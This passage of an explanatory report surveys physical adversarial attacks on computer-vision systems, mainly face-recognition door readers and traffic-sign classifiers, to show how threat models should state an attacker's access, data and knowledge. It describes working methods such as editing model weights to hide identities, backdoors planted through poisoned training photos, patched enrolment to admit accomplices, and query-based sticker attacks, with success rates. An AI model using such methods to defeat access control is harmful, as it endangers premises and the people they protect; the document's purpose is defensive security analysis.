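| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% |
| All conditions | 45.26% | 51.72% |

The simulation's overall average is only about six points too high, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. At close range and a steep angle, it predicted that the patch would work most of the time, but the real patch almost never worked. In the other three conditions shown, the real patch did better than the simulated one.

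Yuan and Zhang propose a better simulation that places the patch in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the actual scene. It correctly predicted failure at close range and steep angles. But it predicted 42.17% success from 3 metres and almost straight on, compared with 24.70% in the photographs. Someone judging a threat model should therefore look for success rates by distance and angle, and for real photographs taken in the conditions that matter at the site.

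### Object, body, light, lens and sensor

A rule against digital editing does not specify which parts of the physical world the attacker controls. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang et al., 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, distinguishes the target object, the camera and the space between them. A finer division is more useful for a threat model, because changing a person's clothes requires different access from changing a public sign, and changing the outside of a lens requires different access from changing the electronics behind it.

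Attackers can change their own appearance as well as objects such as the stop sign. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coat that hides its wearer from software that detects people in thermal images. Small insulating patches inside the coat show up as dark squares on a thermal camera, but the coat looks ordinary to a human guard. The researchers optimised the arrangement of the patches on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, with full knowledge of the detector, and then filmed volunteers turning around at distances of 3 to 7 metres.

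| Clothing | Missed by the detector, indoors | Missed by the detector, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Patches placed at random | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Patches placed by optimisation | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The middle row is a control that separates the effect of the insulation from the effect of optimising its positions. Indoors, insulation by itself made the detector miss about 19 percentage points more people, and the choice of positions added another 54. Without this control, a study could attribute the material's effect to the optimisation.

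The attack also depends on the weather and on the detection threshold the operator sets. Zhu and colleagues note that above about 30°C, the patches come close to body temperature and the pattern fades. The detector reported a person only when its score reached 0.7, and in simulation a lower threshold made the attack less successful but caused more false alarms. A threat model for a thermal camera should therefore specify the temperature range and the threshold, which would not matter in the same way to an attacker who could edit the image.

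An attacker can also leave the object alone and change the light that falls on it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, cast a triangular shadow on traffic signs. They searched for the triangle's position using only the model's scores, averaging over the original image and ten altered copies. The shadow misled a moving camera more than 95% of the time. Because a triangle gives the attacker few choices, Zhong and colleagues found it difficult to make the model output a particular wrong label, so they settled for any wrong label that stayed stable as the camera moved.

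In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) altered the lens with a mostly transparent sticker that had a few coloured dots. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) considers attacks on the sensor, using sound that shakes the camera and blurs its picture, and electromagnetic interference that corrupts the raw image data. Its experiments simulate both effects in software, so they do not show how well a real loudspeaker or transmitter would work.

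| Surface | Example | What the attacker must reach | What the attack affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Stickers on a stop sign, Eykholt and colleagues | The sign, once | Cameras that pass the sign |
| Body | Insulated coat, Zhu and colleagues | Nothing that belongs to the operator | Cameras that see the wearer |
| Light | Shadow on a sign, Zhong and colleagues | A position between the light source and the sign | Cameras that pass while the shadow lasts |
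| Lens | Dotted sticker, Li and colleagues | The camera, once | Whatever that camera sees |
| Sensor | Sound or interference, *Out of Sight, Out of Track* | A position within range of the camera | That camera while the signal lasts |

The operator's procedures can prevent some of these attacks. A guard at a border crossing can tell a traveller to take off glasses or a hat, which removes most of what an attacker can change on the body. Nobody does this at an unattended door, so the threat model there should allow anything a visitor could plausibly wear, as well as portable lamps like the one in the coloured-light attack.

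Broad labels for the surfaces an attacker can change are unreliable because papers can classify the same attack differently. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a light that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave stripes in the picture. Wei and colleagues use such an attack as their example of modifying the camera, while Zhong and colleagues describe the same attack as shining a special light on the object without touching it. Stating in the threat model what the attacker touches and where the attacker stands avoids this confusion.

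### Does a sticker on the lens leave the input alone?

Li and colleagues put their sticker on the camera lens rather than on the object. Its dots appear as faint blurred spots in the same places in every picture, so one arrangement has to work for all images. The attacker cannot add fine detail this way, because anything on the lens surface is blurred. With full knowledge of the classifier, the researchers still got it to give their chosen wrong label about half the time in tests with a real camera. In one case, it classified a keyboard as a computer mouse.

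Under the definition that Kurakin and colleagues use, an attacker who puts a sticker in the scene has not manipulated the digital input. The sticker changes the light before the sensor records it, and the attacker never chooses the numbers that reach the model. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* counts the camera as part of the model's input system and limits a physical attacker to showing things to the camera. Under that definition, the attacker comes closer to having manipulated the input.

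A lens sticker is allowed under a ban on digital manipulation, but the threat model must separately permit the attacker to touch the device. The distinction matters because digital access and access to the device need different defences. Encrypting the link between camera and computer does not stop someone from putting a sticker on the lens, but a housing that visitors cannot reach does. A sticker on a sign can mislead many passing cars, while one on a lens affects a single car wherever it goes.

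*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how to state what an attacker can change. The attacker has unattended access to a car's camera for about as long as a routine parking or service stop, and makes one or a few small scratches on the lens or its cover. The threat model explicitly excludes tampering with the camera's electronics or firmware, the car's software, the model's weights and the data flow. It also specifies that the attacker is absent afterwards and cannot adjust the scratches.

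When a bright light, such as another car's headlight, hits the scratch, a streak appears in the picture. On recorded driving scenes, the streak caused software that estimates distance from a single camera to place vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Tests with scratched acrylic and glass covers also produced large errors. The scratch looks like ordinary wear, so an inspector who would remove an unfamiliar sticker might ignore the scratch.

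Electromagnetic interference is hard to classify because it can corrupt the image data after the sensor has turned light into a signal. The attacker then alters digital values, but from outside and without choosing each one. A rule that bars "access to the digital input" leaves unclear whether this is allowed, so anyone who wants to exclude it should name interference with the sensor.

### When the attacker changes nothing at recognition time

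Under the strict reading, the attacker uses no glasses, stickers, lamps or scratches, so the person at the door looks as usual and the camera works normally. An attack can still succeed if the attacker changed something earlier.

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes an attacker who edits a face recogniser's weights before anyone installs it. The attacker downloads a public model, changes only its last layer and uploads the result as an improved version. This requires knowing the architecture and weights and having some photographs of the people to be misrecognised. The attacker cannot access the training data, does not know who will be in the enrolment database and cannot control the images that the system later compares.

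The edit relies on how the system compares feature vectors. It looks only at the angle between them, and photographs of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction. To hide a person, the attacker calculates the average direction $v$ of that person's vectors, scaled to length 1, and replaces the last layer's weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = (I - vv^{\top})\,W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The subtraction removes the part of every feature vector that points along $v$.

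For example, two photographs of the same person might have the vectors $(0.1,\ 0,\ 0.995)$ and $(-0.1,\ 0,\ 0.995)$. These are about 11 degrees apart, so the system declares a match. Their average direction is $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$, and removing it leaves $(0.1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and $(-0.1,\ 0,\ 0)$, which contain only the small random differences between the photographs. The remaining vectors are 180 degrees apart, so the system classifies the photographs as different people. Other people's vectors barely change, because different people's directions are nearly perpendicular in the 512-dimensional space of the model that Zehavi and colleagues used.

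To make the system confuse two people, the attacker removes the direction that separates the averages of their vectors, which makes the two groups overlap. A further adjustment narrows the merged group so that more pairs fall within the matching threshold.

The researchers altered models to hide ten celebrities, one at a time. The altered models failed to match two photographs of the hidden celebrity between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. In another test, the model classified photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. The reported average for merged pairs in one standard test, 94.82%, is a better guide to the attack's success rate than this single pair. Accuracy on everyone else usually fell by less than 0.05%, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the change. The researchers tested the altered models on collections of photographs,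 not in an installed door reader.

A buyer can check for the simple version of the edit by measuring the weight matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions it can produce. Removing a direction lowers the rank, and training rarely does that. But Zehavi and colleagues describe a version that keeps the full rank and evades the check. A buyer is safer getting the model from a trusted source and verifying that nobody has altered the file.

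Their attacker does not need to change the input at all, because they can write to the model's weights. Other attackers get a similar result through the training data. Shafahi and Huang (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe an attacker who leaves a correctly labelled but specially prepared image on the web, where a company may collect it for training. The trained model then misidentifies a chosen person in an unaltered picture.

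Threat models that restrict an attacker at one stage often give them more power at another. The screen attacker of Zhang and colleagues could not edit the camera's output, but had a phone of the same model and full knowledge of the anti-spoofing network. The lens-scratching attacker is absent when the car makes its mistake, but had sole access to the camera beforehand. *Physical AI* lists persistence and physical proximity, along with access and knowledge, among the ways attackers' capabilities differ. Persistence and proximity are easy to overlook in a threat model that covers only the moment of recognition.

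For the camera-controlled door, a clear restriction could read: "The attacker cannot set or alter any value between the sensor and the lock. The attacker may wear anything the entrance rules permit, may bring a lamp, a print or a screen, and has three attempts. The attacker cannot touch the camera or interfere with its electronics. The attacker has never been able to change the model's weights, its training data or the enrolment records." If the owner cannot vouch for the last sentence because the model came from an unknown account on a public website, the threat model should omit it and the security claim should cover an altered model.

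## Stating which data the attacker can read or add to

An attacker with no password and no way to open the database files can still influence the enrolment records of the camera-controlled door. Every new employee changes these records by enrolling, and some face readers also update a person's record after a successful match. The door's owner may want to state that no attacker can change the records, but a lack of database access is not enough to support that claim.

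### Two databases and five kinds of access

Most face readers depend on two collections of data. The vendor trains the feature extractor on a large set of photographs, and the door's owner keeps the enrolment database, which holds the feature vectors of the people allowed in. *UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that enrolled people seldom appear in the training set. An attacker who steals the training set therefore learns little about who may enter, and adding a person to the enrolment database does not change the model's weights.

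In some smaller systems, the enrolment data is also the training data. If a classifier learns one class per employee, adding an employee means retraining the model. A threat model should specify whether the system it covers works this way, because if it does, anyone who can enrol can also alter the training data.

| Access | What it allows | What the attacker loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the training set | Train a close copy of the model, or plan a backdoor around the real data | Attacks tuned to the exact data |
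| Add to or alter the training set | Plant a backdoor | Backdoors planted through data |
| Hold similar data | Build a surrogate and test an attack on it | Most attacks prepared on a surrogate |
| Read the enrolment database | Learn who is enrolled and which exact record to imitate | Attacks that need the stored record |
| Add to or alter the enrolment database | Make a stranger match a stored record | Attacks through enrolment or automatic updates |

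Some attacks don't require the attacker to read or add to any data. For example, an attacker who already has the model's weights can design a sticker for a road sign without seeing any of the training data.

Backdoor research often assumes that the attacker can both read the training data and add to it. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has the original training set and knows which model the victim will use. The attacker runs a network of the same design on the road pictures to find where a trigger, such as a traffic cone, would influence the model most. An attacker who could add pictures but not read the existing ones would have to choose the trigger's position using other road scenes.

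It is hard to assume that an attacker has no access to similar data for faces, because the web has so many images of them. The assumption is more realistic for a camera that inspects an unusual factory product. Even the no-box attacker is assumed to have a few examples.

Attackers also have less need to read the enrolment database than the restriction suggests. A photograph from social media can often replace the stored one. An attacker may not even need to know who is enrolled if the door accepts a match with anyone in the database. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) extends an attack with faces that each match many people to systems of this kind. Suppose one such face has a probability $p$ of matching any given employee, independently of the others. With $N$ employees enrolled, the chance that it opens the door is

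$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance is about 63% at a company with 1,000 employees. A threat model should therefore state the size of the database even if the attacker cannot read it.

### Planting a backdoor with an everyday object

An attacker who can add to the training set can teach the model to associate an object with an identity. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without everyday objects such as sunglasses, a bandana and earrings. They labelled some of the photographs showing an object as one chosen person, whoever was wearing it, and mixed them into the training set. Training then minimises

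$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\ell$ for its error on one picture. The first sum covers the $n$ clean pictures $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$, and keeps the model accurate on ordinary faces. The second covers the $m$ poisoned pictures $x'_j$, which all carry the chosen person's label $y_t$. After training, the model identifies anyone wearing the sunglasses as that person.

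This attacker can add mislabelled pictures and has photographs of the people in the training set wearing the object, but does not know the architecture or the weights and cannot edit the camera's output.

Six of the seven objects worked well once they appeared in 15% to 25% of the training data. At 25%, sunglasses succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases on three model designs. Earrings succeeded in only 58% on one design and 69% on another, because face models rely little on anything outside the face. On VGG16, accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 98% or more with the six successful objects. On the other two designs, accuracy fell to about 90% for several objects, which a careful buyer might notice.

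The model's classes were the volunteers themselves, so its training set and enrolment records were the same. The result does not directly apply to a door reader whose vendor trained the extractor on strangers.

Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, such as a dishonest crowdworker, who supplied the pictures of only ten of the 75 people in the dataset. A quarter of those pictures showed the object. The attack's success rate still ranged from 68% with white tape to 100% with sunglasses. The crowdworker only needs a job sending pictures to the vendor, not access to its computers. An attacker could also get pictures into the training data by posting them on the web, as with Shafahi and Huang's specially prepared image.

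In a further test, the attacker digitally added sunglasses or a bandana to training pictures. When people later wore the real objects, the attack worked about as well as one trained on photographs of people wearing them. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of backdoors in object detectors, cites contrary evidence from Doan and colleagues, whose attacks with synthetic triggers transferred poorly to real traffic signs. Both results may be right, since a car's camera records signs from a wider range of viewpoints than a face recognition camera records faces.

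### How much data a backdoor needs

Papers usually report the poisoned share of the training data, which is a poor measure of the attacker's effort unless the size of the set is also known. Wenger and colleagues trained on about 428 clean photographs, so a 25% share meant adding roughly 143 poisoned ones. In a set of a million pictures, the same share would be 250,000. A large set may not need the same share, but an experiment on a small set cannot show that a few hundred pictures would be enough to poison a large one.

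*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an insider who secretly adds a few to a few tens of pictures to the training set of a face-recognition badge system. Recent work on physical triggers often assumes that the attacker can add more.

| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, Wenger and colleagues | Everyday objects on the face | 15–25% |
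| Laser-scan object detection, *MOBA* (2025) | "Baby on Board" sign on a vehicle | 15% |
| Camera object detection, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR* | Mug | 30% or 70%, depending on the goal |

The attacker in the last row is a malicious model provider, described by Liu and colleagues, who relies on control of the architecture, the weights and the whole training process rather than on data access. The provider publishes the finished model for others to download, and can poison 70% of the data because nobody else supplies any. A company that trains its own detector on its own pictures is not exposed to this attack, even if outsiders can contribute some of those pictures.

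An attacker's control over training is also sometimes apparent only from the details of an experiment. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes two backdoors for a face recogniser. For the first, the experimenters added 500 poisoned pictures to the training set. The second worked 99.95% of the time when two triggers appeared together and 1.2% of the time when either was missing, which makes accidental discovery unlikely. But the experimenters inserted poisoned pictures into every training batch, which an attacker who can only upload pictures cannot do.

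The attacker's control over the scene also matters, because someone who puts a mug on a table cannot choose where it will appear in the camera's view. Liu and colleagues trained a detector with an older method that always put the trigger in the same corner of the picture. The trigger made the detector mislabel objects 85.23% of the time when it appeared in that corner, but 4.45% on average across the picture. The *DETOUR* attack therefore varies the mug's position, size and angle during training.

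Wenger and colleagues tested four published defences against their backdoors, using the six objects that had worked as triggers. One defence searches a finished model for a small pattern that makes it identify every input as the same person. It missed the backdoor in every model trained with a bandana or a tattoo and found it in 60% of those trained with dot stickers. Another looks for statistical outliers in the training set. It found a little over 40% of the poisoned pictures, and removing them before retraining reduced the attack's success by less than 2%. These defences mostly rely on poisoned pictures producing unusual activity inside the model, but a real object on a real face produces activity much like that of a clean picture.

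### UniID: one enrolled face for several people

Enrolment gives an ordinary employee a limited right to write to a database. Wu and colleagues show how a dishonest employee could use this right to let in accomplices by enrolling while wearing a printed face patch. Afterwards, the employee enters without the patch, and the accomplices enter undisguised under the employee's name.

Under the threat model, neither the insider nor the accomplices can open or edit the database. The insider may enrol once, either by uploading a photograph or by standing in front of a camera, and the model assumes that nobody objects to the patch. The accomplices supply photographs of themselves. The insider has either white-box access to the recognition model or black-box access that reveals only its decisions.

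The patch moves the insider's stored feature vector to a point close enough to everyone in the group. In symbols, the insider needs a patch $\delta$ for which

$$\cos\big(f(V+\delta),\,f(A_i)\big) > \theta \quad \text{for every accomplice } A_i$$

where $V$ is the insider's face, $f$ is the feature extractor and $\theta$ is the lowest similarity the system accepts. In one example the threshold was 0.24. Two accomplices scored 0.20 and 0.18 against the insider's normal enrolment photograph, so the system would have rejected them. Against the patched photograph they scored 0.43 and 0.31. The insider's own scores fell by only about 0.1 and stayed far above the threshold, so an operator who compared the enrolled face with the employee's ID photograph would probably see a match.

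A preliminary test used one insider and ten randomly chosen accomplices, and assumed full knowledge of the ArcFace-18 model. The attack counted as a success only if every accomplice in a group got in. It worked for nine of the ten accomplices individually, but for only 10 of the 45 pairs, 4 of the 120 groups of three, and no larger groups.

Different people's feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, and a vector midway between $n$ perpendicular ones has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each, which stays above 0.24 for groups of up to 17. This suggests that a suitable shared point exists for groups of that size. The difficulty is reaching it with a small patch. In a later test on another model, a patch covering 0.2% of the face image worked for 13% of pairs, while one covering 9.7% worked for every pair and for 70% of groups of ten.

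Wu and colleagues improved the attack by moving the patch to the eyebrows, refining its design and choosing accomplices whose faces the model already placed close to the insider and to one another. For the black-box tests, they designed the patch on 11 surrogate models.

| Test | One accomplice | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-18 known, random accomplices | 90.0% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| ArcFace-18 known, full attack | 100% | 100% | 93% |
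| ArcFace-18 unknown, simulated | 95% | 79% | 45% |
| Face++ (commercial), simulated | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| ArcSoft (commercial), simulated | 86% | 27% | 12% |
| Face++, printed patch and volunteers | 87% | 41% | 2% or less |
| ArcSoft, printed patch and volunteers | 86% | 47% | 2% or less |

In the paper's headline figures of 100% (white-box) and 79% (black-box), the "three users" are the insider and two accomplices. Both figures come from simulations on a research model. With a printed patch and real people, two accomplices got past the commercial systems less than half the time.

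The insider in the simulations also had an unusually wide choice of accomplices, drawn from photograph collections of thousands of people. Wu and colleagues attribute the better results on one collection to its larger number of identities. A real insider has fewer willing friends, and one paid to admit two particular people cannot choose accomplices at all. A threat model for this attack should include the size of the pool from which accomplices are drawn.

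### FIBA: a patch that works for anyone

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes an attack called FIBA, in which a corrupt insider also enrols wearing a patch, but later visitors wear copies of it. The insider does not need the visitors' photographs or names, and could sell copies to strangers. However, each visitor has to arrive wearing the patch, which a guard might notice.

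The attack relies on the small part of the face that a recogniser uses to tell people apart, mainly the area around the eyes. The patch covers that area, so the stored face and the visitor's face share their most important features.

One comparison shows how much the patched enrolment adds to the attack. The experimenters designed another patch in almost the same way, but only the attacker wears it, and the insider enrols with a bare face. They tested both attacks on five models not used to design the patches. On the collection where the difference was largest, the attack succeeded 0.2% to 13.7% of the time without the patched enrolment and 96.1% to 98.8% with it. On an easier collection, the version without patched enrolment reached 85% on one model. Permission to write one record can therefore help an attacker far more than a better patch.

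The physical tests paired five enrolled volunteers with five others who wore printed patches. When both enrolment and entry took place in front of a camera, 24 of 25 attempts succeeded against each of two commercial services, and two of 25 succeeded against a third. On three door devices that also check for a live face, 25, 13 and 5 of 25 attempts succeeded, with up to three adjustments of the patch allowed per attempt. When the patch wearers also wore ordinary face masks, which the devices are advertised as supporting, all 25 attempts succeeded on every device. The masks hid most of the wearers' remaining features, so the match depended on the patch.

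### Biometric Backdoors: poisoning through automatic updates

An outsider can carry out the third attack. Faces change with age, glasses and facial hair, so some systems add new pictures to a user's stored record (the template) after a successful match. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) cites Apple's Face ID as an example. A stranger whom the system wrongly accepts can therefore change the record used for later matches.

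The attacker has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the sensor, but has no digital access to the sensor and has never seen the stored template. In the main version, the attacker also knows the model and the update rule. The attacker wears a series of coloured glasses. The first pair makes the attacker look enough like the victim to pass, and each later pair makes the attacker look a little more like themselves. The system stores a picture at every step and eventually accepts the attacker without glasses.

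The number of steps depends on how the system uses the stored pictures. Imagine ten pictures of the victim at position 0 on a line, with the attacker's bare face at 1.5. The system accepts anything within a distance of 1. If it compares a visitor with the nearest stored picture, one accepted picture at 1 extends the limit to 2, and the attacker is in. If it compares a visitor with the average of all stored pictures, the same picture moves the average by only 1/11. Even if the attacker always presents a face exactly at the limit, the limit after $k$ pictures is

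$$1+\frac{1}{11}+\frac{1}{12}+\dots+\frac{1}{10+k}$$

which first exceeds 1.5 at $k=7$. The experiments showed the same pattern. They used 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim on three models, and counted success once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses.

| System compares a visitor with | After 1 added picture | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
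| The nearest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The attack is physically realizable in principle, but Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses digitally to photographs from a dataset. They did not show that anyone could make a series of real glasses precise enough to carry out the attack.

When the attacker designed the glasses on a surrogate, success after ten pictures fell to around 15%. Even then, the attacker judged which glasses would pass using a rule that the experimenters had fitted to the target system by running the attack on ten other pairs of people. An attacker who could not practise on an identical system would probably do worse.

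The poisoned pictures all shift the template in the same direction, towards the attacker, so the defence proposed by Lovisotto and colleagues compares the directions of consecutive updates and flags pairs that are too similar. It caught more than 99% of attacks at the second added picture, when a system that uses the average still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's bare-faced pictures.

When the detector was set to miss attacks as often as it flagged honest updates, both error rates were between 5% and 8% overall and up to about 15% for users who wore glasses. It needs two updates to compare, so it cannot prevent the first one, which is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed against a system that uses the nearest picture. The tests also did not include attackers who try to evade the detector, for example by waiting for the victim's own updates to come in between.

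All three attacks reach the enrolment database by a route the operator provides, but they suit different attackers.

| | UniID | FIBA | Biometric Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route into the database | An insider enrols once in a patch | An insider enrols once in a patch | An outsider triggers repeated updates |
| Photographs needed | The accomplices | None of the later visitors | One of the victim |
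| Who gets in | A few chosen people | Anyone with a copy of the patch | The attacker |
| Appearance at entry | Undisguised | Wearing the patch | Undisguised after the updates |

To cover insiders, a threat model should state who may enrol, whether they may upload a picture, who checks it, and whether the system updates records without asking for a PIN. It should list uploads separately because they let an insider edit pixels. Someone who may upload any picture can submit a morph, a digital blend of two people's faces, without needing a printed patch.

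### What checks at enrolment can stop

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* recommends checking the quality of enrolment pictures, testing that the face is live and looking for patches. It also suggests requiring a second factor, such as a PIN, at the door and asking visitors to remove face masks. When Wu and colleagues tried patch detectors made for ordinary image classification, the UniID attack still succeeded 79% of the time with one accomplice.

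Wu and colleagues found that their attack could still succeed when the matching threshold was raised to 0.6, which made the system reject nearly 40% of legitimate users. Retraining the model to resist FIBA reduced the similarity between patched faces at first, but as training continued the model became worse at recognising ordinary people and then at resisting the attack too.

A system could add detectors for morphs and fake faces, but Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, got past both kinds by reflecting one person's face from a tablet onto a pane of glass in front of another face. They attacked at the recognition stage, but an insider could try the same method during enrollment. Their test is weak evidence against fake-face detectors, because the face behind the glass was a picture on a laptop. The detectors should have rejected these pictures even without the reflection, but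 they rejected fewer than 6.67% of them.

The simplest check is to have a member of staff photograph each new employee with nothing on their face. Few systems seem to do this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 users, of whom about 85% said that nobody had supervised their enrolment and about half had uploaded a photograph at least once. Supervision would make both patch attacks harder, though none of these studies measured how many disguised employees a supervisor would catch. Wu and colleagues warn that a guard without security training might see the patch without recognising it as an attack.

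## Stating what the attacker knows or can learn about the model

An attacker who plans to fool the camera-controlled door may already know something about its face model, for instance because the vendor uses a public one, and may learn more by querying it. A threat model should state prior knowledge and query access separately because an operator restricts prior knowledge by keeping the software secret, but restricts what queries reveal by limiting attempts and giving terse answers.

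### From full knowledge to a few example images

| Level | Known beforehand | Learned from each query | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model | Nothing the attacker could not calculate | Exact gradients |
| Architecture only | The design, without the weights | Nothing, unless the threat model also allows queries | Train a model of the same design and attack that |
| Scores | Little or nothing | A number, such as the similarity of two faces | Estimate the gradient, or search at random |
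| Decisions only ("hard-label") | Little or nothing | The label, or whether the door opens | The same, with more queries |
| No queries | Nothing about the target, but the attacker may have similar models or plenty of data | Nothing | Attack a surrogate |
| No-box | A few examples of the same kind of data | Nothing | Attack a small model trained on those examples |

Three of the methods in the table depend on transfer, where an attack built on one model also fools another. The order of the rows is only a rough guide to danger, because an attacker who has a close copy of the target but cannot query it may do better than one who can send it a hundred queries.

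Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, offer a finer classification, based on 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They ask whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input, and how much each answer reveals. They also ask how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data, and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. They record separately whether the attacker uses a public pretrained model, since this lets the attacker benefit from data that someone else collected.

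Suya and colleagues' classification has a level between full scores and decisions alone, in which the system returns scores for only the few most likely labels. Many commercial services work this way, yet they found only one attack designed for it. They built a better one, but an existing attack that uses only decisions mostly outperformed it, despite having less information. Published success rates therefore partly reflect how much work researchers have put into attacks at each level. A system that resists the known attacks at a neglected level may not have been tested against a strong one.

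They also found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. They consider this perhaps the most realistic case, because anyone can collect loosely similar pictures from the web.

### Estimating a gradient from the answers

An attacker who sees only scores cannot calculate the gradient, but can estimate it by changing the pattern slightly in a random direction and checking whether the score improves:

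$$\hat g = \frac{S(\delta+\beta u)-S(\delta)}{\beta}\,u$$

Here $\delta$ is the current pattern, $u$ is the random direction, $\beta$ is the size of the change and $S$ is the score for the label the attacker wants. The estimate $\hat g$ points along $u$ if the score rises and the opposite way if it falls. Testing one direction gives little information about the gradient for a picture with thousands of pixels, so the attacker repeats the test many times. Other attacks keep any random change that helps, without estimating a gradient.

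This fails if the system returns only a decision, because a small change usually leaves the label the same and the difference is zero. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, found a way to recover a usable score. Their attack, GRAPHITE, simulates many views of the altered object and counts how often the model gives the wanted label:

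$$S(\delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[F(t_i(x+M\cdot\delta))=y_{tar}\big]$$

$F$ returns the model's label for an image, $t_i$ is one simulated viewpoint and lighting condition, $M$ marks the area of the sticker, and $y_{tar}$ is the label the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the label matches and 0 otherwise. If the model labels 62 of 100 views of a stop sign as "speed limit", the score is 0.62. A slightly better sticker might score 0.65, so the attacker would know to continue in that direction. But each score now takes 100 queries.

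### GRAPHITE's queries and field tests

Feng and colleagues presented GRAPHITE as the first physical attack on a vision system to use only the system's decisions. The attack starts by covering the whole stop sign with a picture of the sign it should be mistaken for. It then removes small squares that contribute little, until only a sticker-sized area remains, and finally adjusts the colours in that area. In the speed-limit attack, adjusting the colours took 20,000 of the 126,800 queries, and choosing the sticker's shape and position took the other 84% or so.

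The researchers put the printed stickers on a full-size stop sign and took 70 photographs in each lighting condition, from up to 40 feet away.

| Wanted label | Queries | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 126,800 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Pedestrians | 142,800 | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Turn left ahead | 123,500 | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% |

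The simulation did not predict that the "turn left" sticker would fail outdoors. Feng and colleagues blame sun glare and a printer that could not reproduce dark blue. When they darkened the outdoor photographs digitally, the success rate rose to 52.9%.

They also attacked a licence-plate reader with printed frames around the plate. The attack took 12,950 queries on average. The software misread one plate in 82.5% of the photographs and another in 67.5%. Without the frame, it misread the second plate 17.5% of the time, so the frame added about 50 percentage points.

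All the queries in these attacks were digital. The researchers ran the sign classifier themselves, and the plate reader was a free program. They submitted edited images with simulated viewpoints and printed the stickers only at the end. GRAPHITE's attacker can therefore edit the digital input thousands of times while preparing the attack, but not during the final attack. This requires a copy of the software or access to an online service that runs it, so someone who can only watch cars from the roadside could not do it.

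### What a query costs when the target is a camera

To query a camera, the attacker has to put an object in front of it and find out how the system responds. At one query a minute, day and night, the average stop-sign attack in the field tests would take about 91 days. Even if the attacker photographed each sticker from 100 positions instead of simulating the views, they would still have to make about 1,300 different stickers.

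To reduce this work, Kurakin and colleagues printed several pictures on each sheet in their 2016 experiment and automatically cropped each one from the photographs. This works with a phone held over a desk, but not at a door that scans one face at a time.

Physical queries are also noisy. The 113 photographs of printouts in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) were taken by hand, and the paper notes that the perspective was never exactly the same. Noise matters because gradient estimation depends on small differences. Suppose the score for an unchanged object has a standard deviation of 0.02 across photographs, and a better pattern raises the score by 0.005. The attacker would need about 32 photographs of each version just to reduce the random error to the size of the improvement.

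Light is easier to adjust than a printed object. In *Invisible Mask*, a 2018 attack using infrared lights in a cap, the experimenter sat in front of a camera while a program displayed the distance between his face and the victim's in the model's feature space. He moved and dimmed the lights by hand to reduce that distance, with a limit of ten minutes per victim. He got within the matching threshold for four victims, whom the researchers had picked from people whose faces were already fairly close to his in that space. The program used his own copy of the model, so he didn't need to query a deployed system.

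An attacker may also be able to query the same model in several places. The installed door might allow three attempts before it locks. An identical unit bought for home use might allow as many as the buyer cares to make, and the vendor's online service might accept uploaded images. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) lists the limits of several such services. Microsoft's allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers, so 10,000 queries take more than eight hours on the free tier and about 17 minutes on a paid one. These limits slow an attacker down far less than the door's lock does. A threat model should therefore give a separate limit for each place and say whether the attacker uploads files or stands in front of a camera.

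### Why an attack on one model can fool another

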